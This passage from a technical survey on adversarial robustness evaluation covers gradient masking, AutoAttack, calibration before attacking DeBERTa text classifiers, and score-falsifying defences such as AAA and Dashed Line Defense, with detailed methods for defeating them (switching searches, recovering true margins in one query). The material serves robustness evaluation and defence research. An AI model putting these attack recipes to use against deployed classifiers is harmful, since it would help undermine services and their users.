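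Adversarial logit pairing withstood attack on MNIST about as well as adversarial training did, but the evidence for its robustness on larger images is much weaker. The stronger attack cut the accuracy of a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues also cite a test in which Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the accuracy of a model trained on full ImageNet to 0.6%.

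Label smoothing reduces logit gaps in a similar way. The developer might train towards a probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of nine others, instead of 1 and 0. A network matches the smoothed labels when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), about 4.5, whereas with a target of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) presents both techniques as ways to imitate the small logit gaps of adversarially trained networks with little compute. Developers also combine smoothing with adversarial training, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that heavy smoothing can then cause gradient masking and inflate measured robustness.

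### Two unusual output layers

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already faced attacks that their designers considered adaptive. Much of the apparent robustness of two of these defences came from how they turned a network's output into class scores.

One defence used the Max-Mahalanobis loss. The network turns an image into a list of numbers g(x), each class has a fixed centre μᵢ, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. The logits are the negative distances to the centres. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, so they dropped the softmax and cross-entropy and instead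 minimised the squared distance ‖g(x) − μᵢ‖² for each wrong class i. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% with changes of at most 0.031.

The other defence used error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, a separate network predicts each bit, and the classifier chooses the class whose codeword matches best. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot reflect real robustness, because changes of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier would then be right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

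The cause was rounding errors that ruined the gradient. They arose when the code passed each network's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, then took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss on the logits, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counted a success at any step of the attack, not just the last. These changes brought accuracy below 5%.

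### Losses that withstand scaling

The margin loss avoids saturation because its gradient is ∇z_y − ∇zⱼ, where j is the strongest wrong class. The weights on these two logit gradients are always 1 and −1, however confident the model is. But the loss still scales with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle cause rounding problems again.

Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss:

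DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attacker maximises the loss, which is positive when the attack has succeeded. For the cat picture, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/300, which is also −0.67. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the constant cancels in each difference. If a small change to the picture brings the logits to 3.1, 2.9 and 1, the loss rises to −0.10, and at 2.9, 3.1 and 1 it reaches +0.10.

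For a targeted attack, the numerator becomes z_y − z_t, where t is the target class. If t had the third-largest logit, the numerator would equal the old denominator and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did. Croce and Hein therefore replace z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. The basic loss needs at least three classes and the targeted version at least four, so neither works on a binary classifier, such as one that labels reviews positive or negative.

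In a comparison on 43 image classifiers, they ran PGD with three losses. They also ran their own variant, Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. The average robust accuracy was:

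| Loss | Best version of PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss on logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Ratio loss | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Changing the loss helped much more than adjusting the step size. The margin and ratio losses performed similarly on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than the ratio loss and never more than 5 points stronger. For networks trained against ℓ2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

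### Calibrating before the attack

Raina and colleagues use another remedy, which also works with two classes and with existing attack software. The attacker looks for a temperature that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on ordinary labelled inputs:

T_a = the T that minimises −Σ log p(correct class; T)

The attacker divides the model's logits by T_a, runs the attack on this rescaled copy, and submits the resulting inputs to the original model. Rescaling does not change the predicted labels, so any input that succeeds against the copy also succeeds against the original.

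They tested this on text classifiers, mainly a DeBERTa language model that labels film reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. They created a sharpened and a flattened version of the same model by changing only its temperature. They also tested DDi, an adversarial training method from image research that makes the model extremely confident. TextFooler and PWWS attack by replacing words, and DeepWordBug by changing characters. The table shows accuracy under attack:

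| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Sharpened | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Sharpened, after calibration | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Flattened | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Flattened, after calibration | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
| DDi training | 56.54% | 61.07% | 66.73% |
| DDi training, after calibration | 18.36% | 23.08% | 22.89% |

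Under DeepWordBug, sharpening appeared to add 45 points of robustness, and calibration removed 44 of them. Calibration also removed 44 of the 47 points that DDi training appeared to add. Raina and colleagues traced DDi's overconfidence to a step in the training code that normalises gradients, so a developer can produce false robustness by accident. When they added this step to PGD-based adversarial training, accuracy under PWWS rose from 26.70% to 64.45%, then fell to 25.20% after calibration.

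Calibration did not help against the flattened model. Raina and colleagues suggest that their optimiser worked poorly because the temperature it needed lay in a narrow range, between 0 and 1. They then searched for the temperature at which DeepWordBug did the most damage on held-out reviews. At that temperature, accuracy under the three attacks fell to 17.82%, 20.86% and 21.98%, close to the ordinary model's accuracy under attack. This search is slower than calibration because each temperature requires a full round of attacks. It would also send a live service many similar queries, which the operator might notice, whereas plain calibration needs only predictions on ordinary inputs.

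Adversarial reviews made by attacking the ordinary model also fooled the DDi model, but less often than attacks on a calibrated copy of the DDi model did. DDi training changes the weights, so the two models do not share all their adversarial inputs. Evaluators of a retrained model should therefore calibrate and attack that model as well as try transferred inputs.

Raina and colleagues also tested whether training at a high temperature gives any real protection. They trained a model at a temperature of 200, without distillation, and calibrated it before each attack. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. Accuracy under attack rose from 18.79% to 26.83% for TextFooler, from 21.36% to 31.49% for PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% for DeepWordBug. It rose less under a fourth attack.

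Raina and colleagues suggest that high-temperature training pushes the logits of different classes further apart and so makes the label harder to change. This explanation is incomplete because larger logits may also change more when the attacker changes a word. Training makes the model more robust only if the gap between logits grows faster than this sensitivity. Carlini and Wagner found no such benefit on MNIST, although they used distillation and a stronger attack. Raina and colleagues' text results vary by up to 5 points between training runs, and they report these results after plain calibration, not after the slower search. Some real gain seems likely, but attacks still succeed on most reviews.

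### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined their two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that reaches another class, also towards nine targets.
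- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. This per-input worst case is always at least as strong as the best single attack, and it is stronger when different attacks break different images. Four CIFAR-10 networks from the 2020 evaluation show why the combination matters. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 or 0.031, and the figures are accuracy under attack:

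| Network | Cross-entropy | Ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Standard adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps when the input changes slightly. FAB failed completely on this network, while Square Attack, which uses no gradient, did best. On the Max-Mahalanobis network, an evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have reported 89% robust accuracy when the true figure was zero. All three gradient attacks gave similar results on the standard adversarially trained network.

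Across 49 models with deterministic outputs, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, where its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Auto-PGD with the ratio loss was the most reliable component. The robust accuracy it found was never more than 12 points above the lowest found by any single attack on the same model, while for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy this gap once reached 89 points.

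Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. To attack the error-correcting codes defence, for example, someone had to read its source code and remove the faulty steps.

For an output-reshaping defence, the larger gap is that none of AutoAttack's four attacks works from labels alone. Three use gradients and Square Attack uses the returned scores, so a defence that corrupts both can weaken all four. The ratio loss cancels a common factor or a constant shift in the logits, but not more complicated changes. Randomised models also need a modified version of AutoAttack that averages over repeated runs. An evaluator with access to the weights should therefore run AutoAttack on an undefended copy, as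 described earlier, and add a decision-based attack such as RayS.

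## Attacking services that return misleading scores by a fixed rule

Rescaling undoes a change of temperature because temperature preserves the order of the margins, so when the returned margin falls, the true margin falls too. A service can also return scores whose margin rises while the true margin falls. An attack that keeps only the changes that lower the returned margin then rejects its best steps, and rescaling cannot fix this. But if the service distorts the scores by a fixed rule, the same input always gets the same scores, so an attacker can learn the rule and adjust the search to it.

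### How AAA rewrites the scores

Chen and colleagues built the first defence of this kind in 2022 and named it Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA. It runs after the classifier, uses only its logits, and handles each query in four steps.

1. It computes the margin l, the highest logit minus the second highest. The service doesn't know the correct label, so it treats the predicted class as correct.
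2. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and finds the midpoint of the interval that contains l: m = (⌊l/τ⌋ + 1/2) × τ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, margins from 0 to 6 have the midpoint 3 and margins from 6 to 12 have the midpoint 9.
3. It chooses the margin to show, using one of the two curves below.
4. It adjusts the logits until they have that margin and a sensible confidence.

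The two curves are

linear: shown = m − α (l − m)

sine: shown = l − α τ sin(2π (l − m) / τ)

The number α sets the strength of the reversal. Chen and colleagues use τ = 6 for both curves, with α = 1 for the linear one and α = 0.7 for the sine. The table gives the margin that each curve aims for as an attack lowers the true margin:

| True margin | Shown, linear | Shown, sine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 11.64 |
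| 7 | 11 | 10.64 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.64 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.64 |

Suppose Square Attack has reached a true margin of 5 on the linear version and tries a square that lowers it to 4. The shown margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attack rejects a good step. It would accept a square that raised the true margin to 5.5, because the shown margin would fall to 0.5.

The borders between intervals make it even harder for the attack to progress. When the true margin drops from just above 6 to just below it, the shown margin falls from almost 12 to almost 0, so the attack accepts the step. Any further reduction that leaves the true margin between 0 and 6 then raises the shown margin, so the attack rejects it. The attack can succeed only if a single change takes the true margin from nearly 6 to below zero.

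Step 4 exists because users need the confidence scores. The defence looks for logits z that minimise

|margin(z) − shown| + β × |confidence(z) − target|

Here, confidence(z) is the highest probability after softmax. The target is the confidence that ordinary temperature scaling would give, with the temperature tuned on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images or 5,000 ImageNet images. The weight β is 5. The equation has no closed-form solution, so a standard optimiser takes 100 small steps for each query. This adds about 0.15 milliseconds to an inference time of about 1 millisecond.

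The two goals can conflict. If the top two logits differ by 1, the top class can't have a probability above 73%, however low the other logits are. So an image that should get 99% confidence can't also have a shown margin of 1, and the optimiser has to compromise. In the traces Chen and colleagues plot, the shown margin mirrors the true one closely but is somewhat lower than the ideal curve. They report that expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.52% to 2.46%.

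### Results against ordinary attacks

The main experiment used a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack and a budget of 8/255. It compared the linear version with an undefended network and with an adversarially trained one:

| | Undefended | Adversarial training | AAA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.78% | 87.02% | 94.84% |
| 100 queries | 39.38% | 78.30% | 81.36% |
| 2,500 queries | 0.09% | 67.44% | 80.59% |

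After 2,500 queries, accuracy was 13 points higher with AAA than with adversarial training, and AAA did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, another WideResNet's accuracy under attack was 62.51% with AAA, 51.11% with adversarial training and 9.25% with no defence.

The comparison favours AAA because Square Attack is guided by the scores that AAA falsifies. Adversarial training changes the network itself, so its protection doesn't depend on which outputs the attacker sees.

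The last two rows of the table show that the attack lowered accuracy by 13 points in its first 100 queries and by less than one point in the next 2,400. On the adversarially trained network, it was still making progress. An attack that stops improving so early is probably stuck if the network is known to have adversarial inputs for almost every image. An evaluator who sees such a plateau should look for the cause before reporting the accuracy.

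Four other attacks that follow the returned scores left accuracy between 76.71% and 85.95%, while QueryNet reduced it to 49.63%. QueryNet uses the returned scores to train surrogate networks that imitate the target. Small reversals in the scores probably affect a surrogate less, because it has to learn only roughly where the classes lie.

Changing the attacker's loss did not help the attack. Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack with the logit margin, the probability margin and cross-entropy against an adversarially trained network with AAA added, and accuracy stayed between 82.57% and 82.92%. A different loss can restore a vanished gradient, but all three losses are computed from the same falsified scores.

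### Searching in the opposite direction

An attacker who knows that the linear curve runs backwards can simply keep the changes that raise the shown margin. Chen and colleagues tested this opposite search, as well as a search that tries both directions, with 100 queries per image:

| Accuracy after 100 queries | Undefended | AAA, linear | AAA, sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack | 39.38% | 81.36% | 78.34% |
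| Both directions | 57.09% | 62.91% | 76.69% |
| Opposite direction | 94.78% | 57.31% | 76.41% |

The opposite search lowers the linear version's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. It doesn't break every image because it can't cross the borders. Just above a true margin of 6, the shown margin is almost 12, but it drops sharply when a step crosses the border, so the search rejects that step. Images whose true margin starts below 6 have no border left to cross, so the search leads directly to a wrong label.

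The opposite search achieves nothing on the undefended network, so an attacker has to know whether the defence is present. Chen and colleagues count this uncertainty as protection, but a simple probe to resolve it might need only a few dozen queries. The attacker gradually blends the image into a picture of another class and records the displayed margin at each step. With the linear version of AAA, the margin would repeatedly climb and then drop suddenly.

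Chen and colleagues introduced the sine curve to remove the sudden drops. With it, the model kept 76% to 77% accuracy against both tailored searches, and they concluded that defenders can easily withstand adaptive attacks. But the tests used only 100 queries, which is very few for an attack that must first get around the misleading scores.

### Switching direction when progress stalls

Two papers from 2026 independently proposed a better search. It starts like an ordinary attack, keeping changes that lower the shown margin. After a set number of rounds without progress, it switches to keeping changes that raise the shown margin, then switches back when that stalls too, and continues alternating. Dashtbani and colleagues call their version the Pendulum attack and switch after 5 or 10 rounds without progress. Fu and colleagues switch after 23, the number that worked best for the attacker in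 their tests.

Both added the idea to Square Attack and tried it on the sine version. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the success rate rose from 45.80% to 74.88% when the attack switched after 5 rounds and to 81.42% when it switched after 10. Fu and colleagues used ImageNet, where a network named RegNet-Y kept 61.7% accuracy under the ordinary attack and 41.5% under the switching one. Javeri and colleagues later ran the Pendulum attack on a vision transformer. All three papers allowed changes of 0.05, so the success rates can stand side by side, although the query budgets differ:

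| Network | Query budget | Ordinary Square Attack | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 45.80% | 81.42% |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 47.6% | 63.2% |
| RegNet-Y, ImageNet | 2,500 | 38.3% | 58.5% |
| MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 2,500 | 29.5% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 26.74% | 40.53% |

The linear version did even worse against tailored attacks. On RegNet-Y, its accuracy was 79.9% under ordinary attacks, higher than the sine version's, but fell to 17.5% under tailored ones. The sine version therefore gives up some protection against ordinary attacks to lose less accuracy under tailored ones.

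The attacker doesn't need to know whether the defence is there, because the switching attack also works on undefended models, though less well than the ordinary attack. On the undefended RegNet-Y, switching left 6.9% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the ordinary attack, and the result on WideResNet-50 was similar. The gap was larger on MaxViT-T, where switching left 39.1% accuracy, compared with 15.1%. An attacker who can run both could try the ordinary attack first, then use the switching attack on the images where it failed.

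Success required more queries, with the average in the CIFAR-10 test rising from 115 to 2,946. These averages cover only successful attacks, so the second includes images that the ordinary attack never broke. If the images that the ordinary attack did break still took about 115 queries each, the additional images took about 6,600 each. An attacker can avoid this increase by using RayS, which AAA doesn't affect and which averaged about 800 queries in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier.

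### Why smooth curves fail

Any smooth curve consists of stretches where the shown margin either rises or falls as the true margin rises. An attacker can reduce the true margin by lowering the shown margin on rising stretches and raising it on falling ones. An attacker who alternates between these two searches always has one that works.

With the sine curve, the turning points lie at true margins of about 4.3 and 1.7. Starting from a true margin of 6, the attack first lowers the shown margin from 6 to 0.2, while the true margin falls to 4.3. The attack stalls there, then reverses and raises the shown margin to 5.8, which brings the true margin down to 1.7. After reversing once more, it lowers the shown margin to zero and the label changes.

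In practice, the attack takes a less direct route. The shown margin is higher on both sides of a turning point, so after a switch the attack may climb back towards a true margin of 6 and lose its progress. It then needs more switches to recover, which probably accounts for many of the queries it uses. A large step can also skip a turning point, and Square Attack takes large steps early on.

Making the curve steeper or the waves longer changes how much work each stretch takes, but the argument still holds. Fu and colleagues concluded that a rule meant to mislead both searches must have breaks in it.

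### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues presented such a rule in February 2026 under the name Dashed Line Defense. It again divides margins into intervals of length τ. Let b be the lower end of the interval that contains the true margin l, and let h be a number between 0 and 1. The rule has two branches:

high branch: shown = b + hτ + (1 − h)(l − b)

low branch: shown = b + hτ − h(l − b)

On the high branch, a smaller true margin gives a smaller shown margin. On the low branch, a smaller true margin gives a larger one. A fixed pattern of narrow strips decides which branch applies. With the default τ = 6 and h = 0.3, each strip is 0.12 wide, and neighbouring strips belong to different branches. The defence then changes the score of the top class until the margin matches. For true margins near 5, the rule gives:

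| True margin | Branch | Shown margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | high | 5.37 |
| 5.0 | low | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | high | 5.23 |
| 4.7 | low | 0.39 |
| 4.6 | high | 5.02 |

An ordinary attack at a true margin of 5.1 accepts the step to 5.0, because the shown margin falls from 5.37 to 0.30. It then gets stuck, since every smaller true margin down to zero has a shown margin above 0.30. If it switches to maximising the shown margin, it accepts the step to 4.9, where the shown margin is 5.23, and gets stuck again because every candidate with a smaller true margin has a lower shown margin. It can get further only by jumping out of the whole interval or through a run of candidates that happen to land on the right branch.

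This works only if the strips are narrow. If they are wide, an attack that takes small steps stays on one branch for a while, and its comparisons become consistent again. Fu and colleagues found that protection against the switching attack weakened considerably as they widened the strips, and that switching also worked when the high branch covered less than 1.5% of each interval.

Dashed Line Defense makes confidence scores less reliable. It has no counterpart to AAA's calibration step, so it can return 57% confidence for one image and 99.3% for a nearly identical one. With two classes, these scores correspond to margins of 0.30 and 5.0. Fu and colleagues recommend a large τ where exact scores matter less. But AAA's designers justified rewriting scores, rather than hiding them, on the grounds that users need reliable confidence scores. A service that can do without reliable scores could return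 only the label.

### A bound on one search procedure

Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often an ordinary attack can succeed, even with unlimited queries. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The attack changes the input by at most a fixed distance in each step, and a change of that size alters the true margin by less than ε.
- The unaltered image has a true margin of at least τ.
- The rule picks the high branch at random with probability p for each query, instead of using fixed strips.

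The success probability is then at most p^k, where k = ⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋.

With steps smaller than ε, the attack needs at least k accepted steps before it can change the label. If any of these steps lands on the low branch, every better candidate nearby looks worse and the attack fails. All k steps must therefore land on the high branch, and each does so with probability p.

With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, k is 11 and the bound is 1 in 2,048, or 0.05%. The bound rises quickly when single steps have more effect, to 25% at ε = 2 and 50% at ε = 3. Large effects are likely because Square Attack begins with large squares at the full perturbation budget. In the ImageNet tests, the ordinary attack still broke 28% of images on one network, so the assumptions with a small ε don't hold there.

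The bound also covers only an attacker who compares two shown margins and always keeps the candidate with the lower one. Its claim about "unlimited queries" applies only to that attacker. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who follows the label alone, and so never compares margins, or one who sometimes accepts a worse candidate. Fu and colleagues tested the second kind with simulated annealing, which accepts a worse candidate with a probability that shrinks as the attack goes on. It damaged their defence more than switching did.

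A second theorem gives a minimum for the expected number of switches in the switching attack, 2⌊(τ − 2ε)/ε⌋ p(1 − p), which is 5 for the same values. If the attack waits 23 rounds before each switch, 5 switches take about 115 rounds, a small part of 2,500 queries. The defence did much better in the tests than this minimum implies, so the evidence for its strength against switching comes from the experiments.

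The random branch makes the proof possible, but Fu and colleagues point out that it would be a poor choice for a real service. An attacker could send the same image repeatedly until two different margins came back. The larger one always belongs to the high branch, where lower means better. They say this takes an average of 5 queries per image for p = 0.5, but the correct average is 3, because each query after the first has an even chance of returning a different margin. Because of this weakness, they recommend the version with fixed strips, which behaves similarly in their tests, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

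### Recovering the true margin

Fixed strips stop an attacker from comparing repeated answers, but they allow something simpler. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which branch a shown margin comes from. Their own formulas imply otherwise. Within each interval, the high branch produces only values of b + hτ or more, and the low branch only values of b + hτ or less. Both stay inside the interval, so the shown margin also reveals b. An attacker who knows τ and h can solve for the true margin:

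if shown − b is above hτ: l = b + (shown − b − hτ)/(1 − h)

otherwise: l = b + (hτ − (shown − b))/h

With the default values, hτ is 1.8. A shown margin of 0.30 is below this, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. A shown margin of 5.23 is above it, so the true margin is (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. Both agree with the table. The attacker needs one query per image and doesn't need to know where the strips are. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker first takes their logarithms, as with a changed temperature. Rounding adds some error, and dividing by 0.3 roughly triples it when the shown margin is below hτ.

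Fu and colleagues tested four rules for accepting candidates, but not this calculation. It should make Square Attack nearly as strong as it is against the undefended model, and it is the first thing to try on a defence of this kind. An attacker who doesn't know τ and h could probably estimate them by sending a series of slightly different images. The shown margins would fall on two sets of slopes, with steepness that depends on h and spacing that depends on τ.

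The linear version of AAA has the same weakness in theory. With α = 1, the true margin is 2m − shown, so if m = 3, a shown margin of 1 means a true margin of 5. In practice this recovers the true margin only approximately, because the calibration step returns a margin that is close to the intended one but not exact. The sine version is harder to reverse because, over most of the range, three true margins produce the same shown margin. For example, a shown margin of 1.36 could come from a true margin of 5.0, 3.5 or 0.3.

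An evaluator can find such weaknesses without any algebra. They can run the same few thousand images through the model with and without the defence, then plot the true margins against the shown ones. If the points form a curve or a set of lines, and each shown value corresponds to only one true value, the evaluator can build a lookup table and use it to recover the true margins during an attack.

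### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and Dashed Line Defense change the size of the margin without regard to the image. Gradient Confusion Defense (Javeri et al., October 2026) also takes into account which changes to the image would lower the margin, and is designed to return scores that direct an attacker towards different changes.

Let f be the true difference between the two highest probabilities, and let f̃ be the same difference in the returned probabilities. The defence chooses the returned probabilities ỹ to

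minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

where ŷ stands for the true probabilities and both gradients are with respect to the image. For gradients of a given length, the inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. The constraint limits the sum of the changes to all the probabilities. Javeri and colleagues set ξ = 0.5, which lets 25 percentage points move from some classes to others. The top class must also stay the same.

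To solve this, the defence needs the Jacobian J, a table of how much each logit changes with each colour value of the image. For CIFAR-10, it has 10 × 3,072 entries. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute J and the gradient g of the true probability difference with respect to the logits.
2. Compute the ideal false gradient, −JᵀJg. Among all logit gradients of a given length, this one makes the inner product most negative.
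3. Search for probabilities within the limit ξ whose own gradient lies as close as possible to that ideal.
4. Rescale the result so that it sums to one. If another class has come first, add the difference to the original top class and subtract it from the other.

On ImageNet, the search covers only 20 of the 1,000 classes to save time. The defence adds about 15% to inference time and, unlike AAA, needs the model's weights. Its final steps can also exceed the limit on total change. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the total change averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25.

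The cat picture from the first section has true probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. The service can move 0.25 from cat to fox within the limit, which gives misleading scores of 0.594, 0.114 and 0.292. An attacker then takes fox to be the closest rival and pushes the image towards it, although dog is much nearer.

The defence still can't stop the attacker from pushing away from cat. If p is the returned probability of the top class and q that of the runner-up, the gradient of p − q gives the top logit the weight p(1 − p + q), which is never negative, and the runner-up's logit the weight −q(1 − q + p), which is never positive. The ideal in step 2 would usually require the opposite signs, which no answer that keeps the label can produce. The defence can therefore change the gradient's direction in the logits but not reverse it.

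### What the measured angles mean

During Square Attack, Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the defended scores. For ten ImageNet images, with 200 rounds each, they report angles from 24.5° to 84.4°, many near 50°, while AAA's angles clustered near 0°. For ten CIFAR-10 images over 100 rounds, the mean angle stayed around 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA.

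All the angles they quote for their defence are below 90°, so an attacker who follows the false gradient still lowers the true margin, but more slowly than by following the true gradient. For small steps of equal length, the ratio of the two rates is the cosine of the angle. For random search, one of their theorems shows that the attacker misjudges at least a share θ/π of the steps, where θ is the angle in radians, provided the steps are small enough and every answer comes from the defence.

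| Angle | Progress per step, compared with the true gradient | Steps misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 98% | 6% |
| 28° | 88% | 16% |
| 50° | 64% | 28% |
| 84.4° | 10% | 47% |

At 28°, about one comparison in six is wrong, and at 50° a little more than one in four. These errors slow a search but don't stop it. The theorem also subtracts a correction that grows with the step size and the number of colour values. For the large squares that Square Attack uses, this correction may exceed the first term, in which case the theorem gives no useful bound.

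Another theorem covers attacks that estimate the gradient. The true gradient shrinks as the attack approaches a minimum, and the theorem gives an upper bound on its average size during the attack. Javeri and colleagues argue that their defence loosens this bound and so forces the attacker to use more queries. But loosening an upper bound doesn't prove that the attack will do worse. Fu and colleagues had made the same objection to an earlier analysis of a noise defence, writing that it needed lower bounds but obtained only upper ones. Javeri and colleagues' argument also requires a negative inner product, which means an angle above 90°. At the angles they report, the inner product is positive, so the term containing it tightens the bound.

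AAA's small angles don't show that it is easy to attack, either. A rule that changes only the size of the margin can produce only angles near 0° or 180°. A greedy attack on the sine curve stops just before the curve turns, where the angle is still close to 0° but any longer step appears to make the attack worse. On the CIFAR-10 network, ordinary Square Attack succeeded 43% of the time against AAA and 31% of the time against Gradient Confusion Defense. This difference is smaller than we would expect from the angles, so the angle can explain only part of how these defences work.

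No simple formula recovers the true margin from Gradient Confusion Defense, because the distortion depends on the Jacobian, which an attacker doesn't have. In this respect it is stronger than Dashed Line Defense. But Javeri and colleagues tested it only with tailored attacks borrowed from other defences. The Pendulum attack succeeded on 30.12% of images. The other attack averages the answers to repeated queries, which can't help when the defence always returns the same answer to the same query. An attack designed for this defence could exploit the fact that it shapes only the difference between the top two probabilities. The attacker could fix one wrong class at a time and track the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the top class's, so that a false runner-up no longer diverts the search.

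## Attacking services that randomise their scores

A service can also add fresh randomness to every answer, so the same image gets different scores each time. The attacker can respond by repeating each query and averaging the answers. The more repeats this takes, the more protection the randomness gives. An attacker may not need to repeat queries at all against Random Logit Scaling, a defence from 2026.

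### Where the noise enters

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to the image before it reaches the classifier (*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*). Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the features, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next (*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*). Aithal and Li (2022) add it to the returned probabilities, but only when the highest one is below a threshold (*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*). Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a random factor.

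Dashtbani and colleagues measured what each option costs on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Where the noise enters | Accuracy lost (points) | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0.027 |
| Image, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.030 |
| Image, standard deviation 0.02 | 3.44 | 0.045 |
| Features | 0.64 | 0.027 |
| Logits | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| Scale of the logits, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 0.040 |
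| Scale of the logits, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 0.045 |

Random scaling keeps every label but makes confidence less reliable, while noise in the features or logits changes some labels without making confidence less reliable. The "logits" row is meant to represent Aithal and Li's defence, although they add their noise after the softmax.

Adding noise only when the model's confidence is below a threshold limits the damage to ordinary users, whose images rarely get low confidence. On ImageNet, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points with a threshold of 0.3, and by nearly 5 with a threshold above 0.6. But with a threshold of 0.3, an image on the decision boundary between two classes with probabilities of 0.45 each gets no noise. An attacker could try to stay in such regions by pushing the image towards a single strong rival class.

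A designer can calculate how often noise will change a label. If the top class leads a rival by δ and each probability gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the rival comes first with probability Φ(−δ / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar formula but divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. For a lead of 0.5 and a target of 1% changed labels, that formula allows σ = 0.33, which would change about 14% of labels.

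When noise can change the label, the evaluator also has to define a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the class with the highest expected score is wrong. Counting any single wrong answer as a success is much more lenient, because if noise flips the label of an unaltered image 1% of the time, 100 queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong label.

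### How averaging restores a comparison

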